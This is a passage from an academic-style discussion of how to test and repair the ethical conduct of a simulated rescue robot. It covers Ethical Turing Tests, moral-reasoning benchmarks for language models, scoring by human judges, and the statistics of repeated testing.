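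Haas (2020), in *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, deals more directly with conduct. She proposes using the principles of reinforcement learning to study how people make moral decisions, and then using the results to design systems that could pass the test. Her example is a grid world in which an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. This might well produce an agent that trades the way people do, but an agent learning a duty should not aim to match people's conduct. If people cheat a customer in one sale out of twenty, an agent indistinguishable from them would cheat just as often.

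An Ethical Turing Test asks observers whether the agent's decisions or actions were ethically adequate, without requiring the agent to imitate a human. This is close to the audit by fresh judges. Dargasz would also show the observers the agent's reasoning, so that they can correct its rules as well as its conduct. That helps with repairs, but the judges should record their verdicts on the conduct before they see the reasoning, in case it sways them.

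### Benchmarks of moral reasoning

Several recent benchmarks for language models grade reasoning as well as verdicts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, test whether a model can identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, attach reasons to them, reach a coherent judgement and notice when it lacks information. They criticise earlier tests for mostly using ready-made scenarios with the relevant features already highlighted. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in *MoReBench*, also grade reasoning and allow for more than one moral outlook. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) goes further and treats grading reasoning chains as a precondition for claiming that a model can reason.

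A model may give acceptable answers by copying the surface of moral talk. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and co-authors call this the facsimile problem and recommend combining tests that try to break a model's apparent competence with tests that try to confirm it. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure moral competence. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that benchmarks lead to different conclusions about the same abilities because they define moral competence differently. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring structural conditions instead of comparing models with a human baseline.

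A more basic limitation of these benchmarks for testing a robot's duties is that they grade only what a model writes. A model could describe the swimmer's plight perfectly and then steer the robot to the wrong side of the pier. The bridge-world agent had the right rules, but its faults were in where it walked and whom it reached first. A robot whose model scores highly for reasoning could therefore still breach its duty often.

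But some of the ideas carry over to recordings. The designer can hide the swimmer among driftwood and passing boats instead of placing him alone in open water. Fog over the bridge would test whether the robot slows down when it can't see whether anyone is there.

### What the test should score

Not everyone accepts that judges' verdicts are the right measure of the agent's conduct. Dargasz grants that total reward is a coherent measure for anyone who thinks that numbers can capture moral value and that the agent ought to maximise it. Even then, a total can hide failures. In one of the thesis's tests, the agent earned 417 rescue rewards in 396 episodes with somebody in the water. Some episodes must have included more than one rescue, so the total does not show whether every episode included at least one.

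Counting pushes and drownings avoids that problem and measures what matters most to the people in the water. But outcomes also depend on luck and the environment. The agent that always rushed to the rescue saved far fewer people when the simulated water was more dangerous, though it behaved the same way. Dargasz argues that it had the same reason to attempt the rescue in both settings, so saving fewer people does not show that it acted less ethically. On this view, an evaluator should examine whether the agent acts on sound reasons.

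Outcomes are still useful in this account. If the agent's reasoning regularly leads to bad results, the judge should reconsider the reasoning the agent was taught. The judge can then give the agent any change of mind as feedback, provided the agent can take expected outcomes into account. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment between principles and judgements reflective equilibrium. *Limitations of Computational Morality* warns that attempts to base machine ethics on it go wrong if they skip analysing the moral concepts involved.

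This view seems right about outcomes, but it seems to give reasons too much weight. When the dangerous spot moved, the rule-guided agent kept its rules but completed a rescue in only a quarter of the episodes that called for one. Someone inspecting its reasons would have found nothing wrong. There is a case for examining reasons when nobody can test enough conduct. According to UAB, the university of one of its authors, the *Nature* paper holds that proof of moral competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. A delivery robot in a simulator is easier to test because the designer can stage thousands of runs.

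Judges' verdicts on the robot's conduct look like the best basis for deciding whether it is ready. Judges can excuse a drowning caused by bad luck, which a count of drownings would still include, and they can object to a botched rescue even if the robot's rules are excellent. After they record their verdicts, the designer can show them the totals. If they then reject the rushing they had accepted, the standard changes and the robot needs another round of training.

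### After a failed test

When fresh judges reject a run, the designer should ask them which duty the agent had and what it should have done. An agent with explicit rules records the duty it acted on, so the designer can compare that duty with the one the judges name. If the judges name the same duty and still object, the learned reward misrepresents what fulfils it. The designer can fix this by collecting new judgements on how to carry out that duty and refitting its reward, without changing the rules.

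If the judges name a different duty or priority, the rules are wrong. Suppose they object that the robot should have waited for the bridge to clear because the swimmer had plenty of time. Dargasz suggests splitting the duty to rescue in two. Getting people out before they drown would rank above not pushing, and getting them out as quickly as possible would rank below it. The robot would then wait for the bridge to clear unless the swimmer would drown in the meantime.

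That repair needs a number specifying how sure the robot must be that there is enough time. Dargasz calls such numbers ethical hyper-parameters and argues that they should come from the judges instead of the programmer. The robot's explanations should also include them, because otherwise it may report that it is carrying out a rescue while onlookers see it standing still.

Sometimes the fault lies in the agent's predictions, not in the rules or the idea of fulfilment. The agent that pushed a person off its usual bridge in 438 of 1,000 episodes needed a better predictor. It had failed to predict the danger because that person had stood on the other bridge during training.

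An agent trained on a single reward has no record of its duties. When judges reject one of its runs, the designer can compare the reward for that run with the reward for a run of the same scene that the judges accept. If the accepted run has the higher reward, training failed to produce that behaviour. If the rejected run has the higher reward, the reward is wrong, and a trial in which the robot has no package to deliver helps to locate the error. If the robot behaves well in that trial, the weight on its duty is probably too small.

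After the repair, the robot needs a new test with new scenes and new judges, because the failed runs have become training data. The test should include the duties that the robot passed before, since retraining one part can disrupt another. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. A robot with a breach rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 episodes without a breach. If ten successive versions all have that breach rate, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A designer who expects to need ten attempts should use about 530 episodes in each, which reduces this chance to about 5 per cent.

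The judges may also be wrong, so someone needs the authority to overrule them. Developers already have a good deal of influence without overruling anyone. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, finds that the company often exercises its judgement early, by choosing principles, labels and thresholds. The robot's designer similarly chooses the pass mark and decides which judges to exclude as careless. It is safer to settle before the test who may overrule a verdict, and on what grounds.

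It is fairly easy to check whether the judges misread the facts or treated two swimmers differently for no relevant reason. In either case the designer can correct the record and ask again. A plain moral disagreement is harder to resolve, and Dargasz leaves open who is entitled to act as judge and how to decide it. Because the designer wants to finish the job, somebody else should decide, perhaps a panel of ethicists and people who use the bridge, who give their reasons in writing. A cautious rule would let the panel forbid conduct that the judges accept but never permit conduct that they reject. This works for most prohibitions but fails when one person is drowning and another blocks the bridge, because a panel that forbids the robot to cross also permits it to leave somebody in the water.
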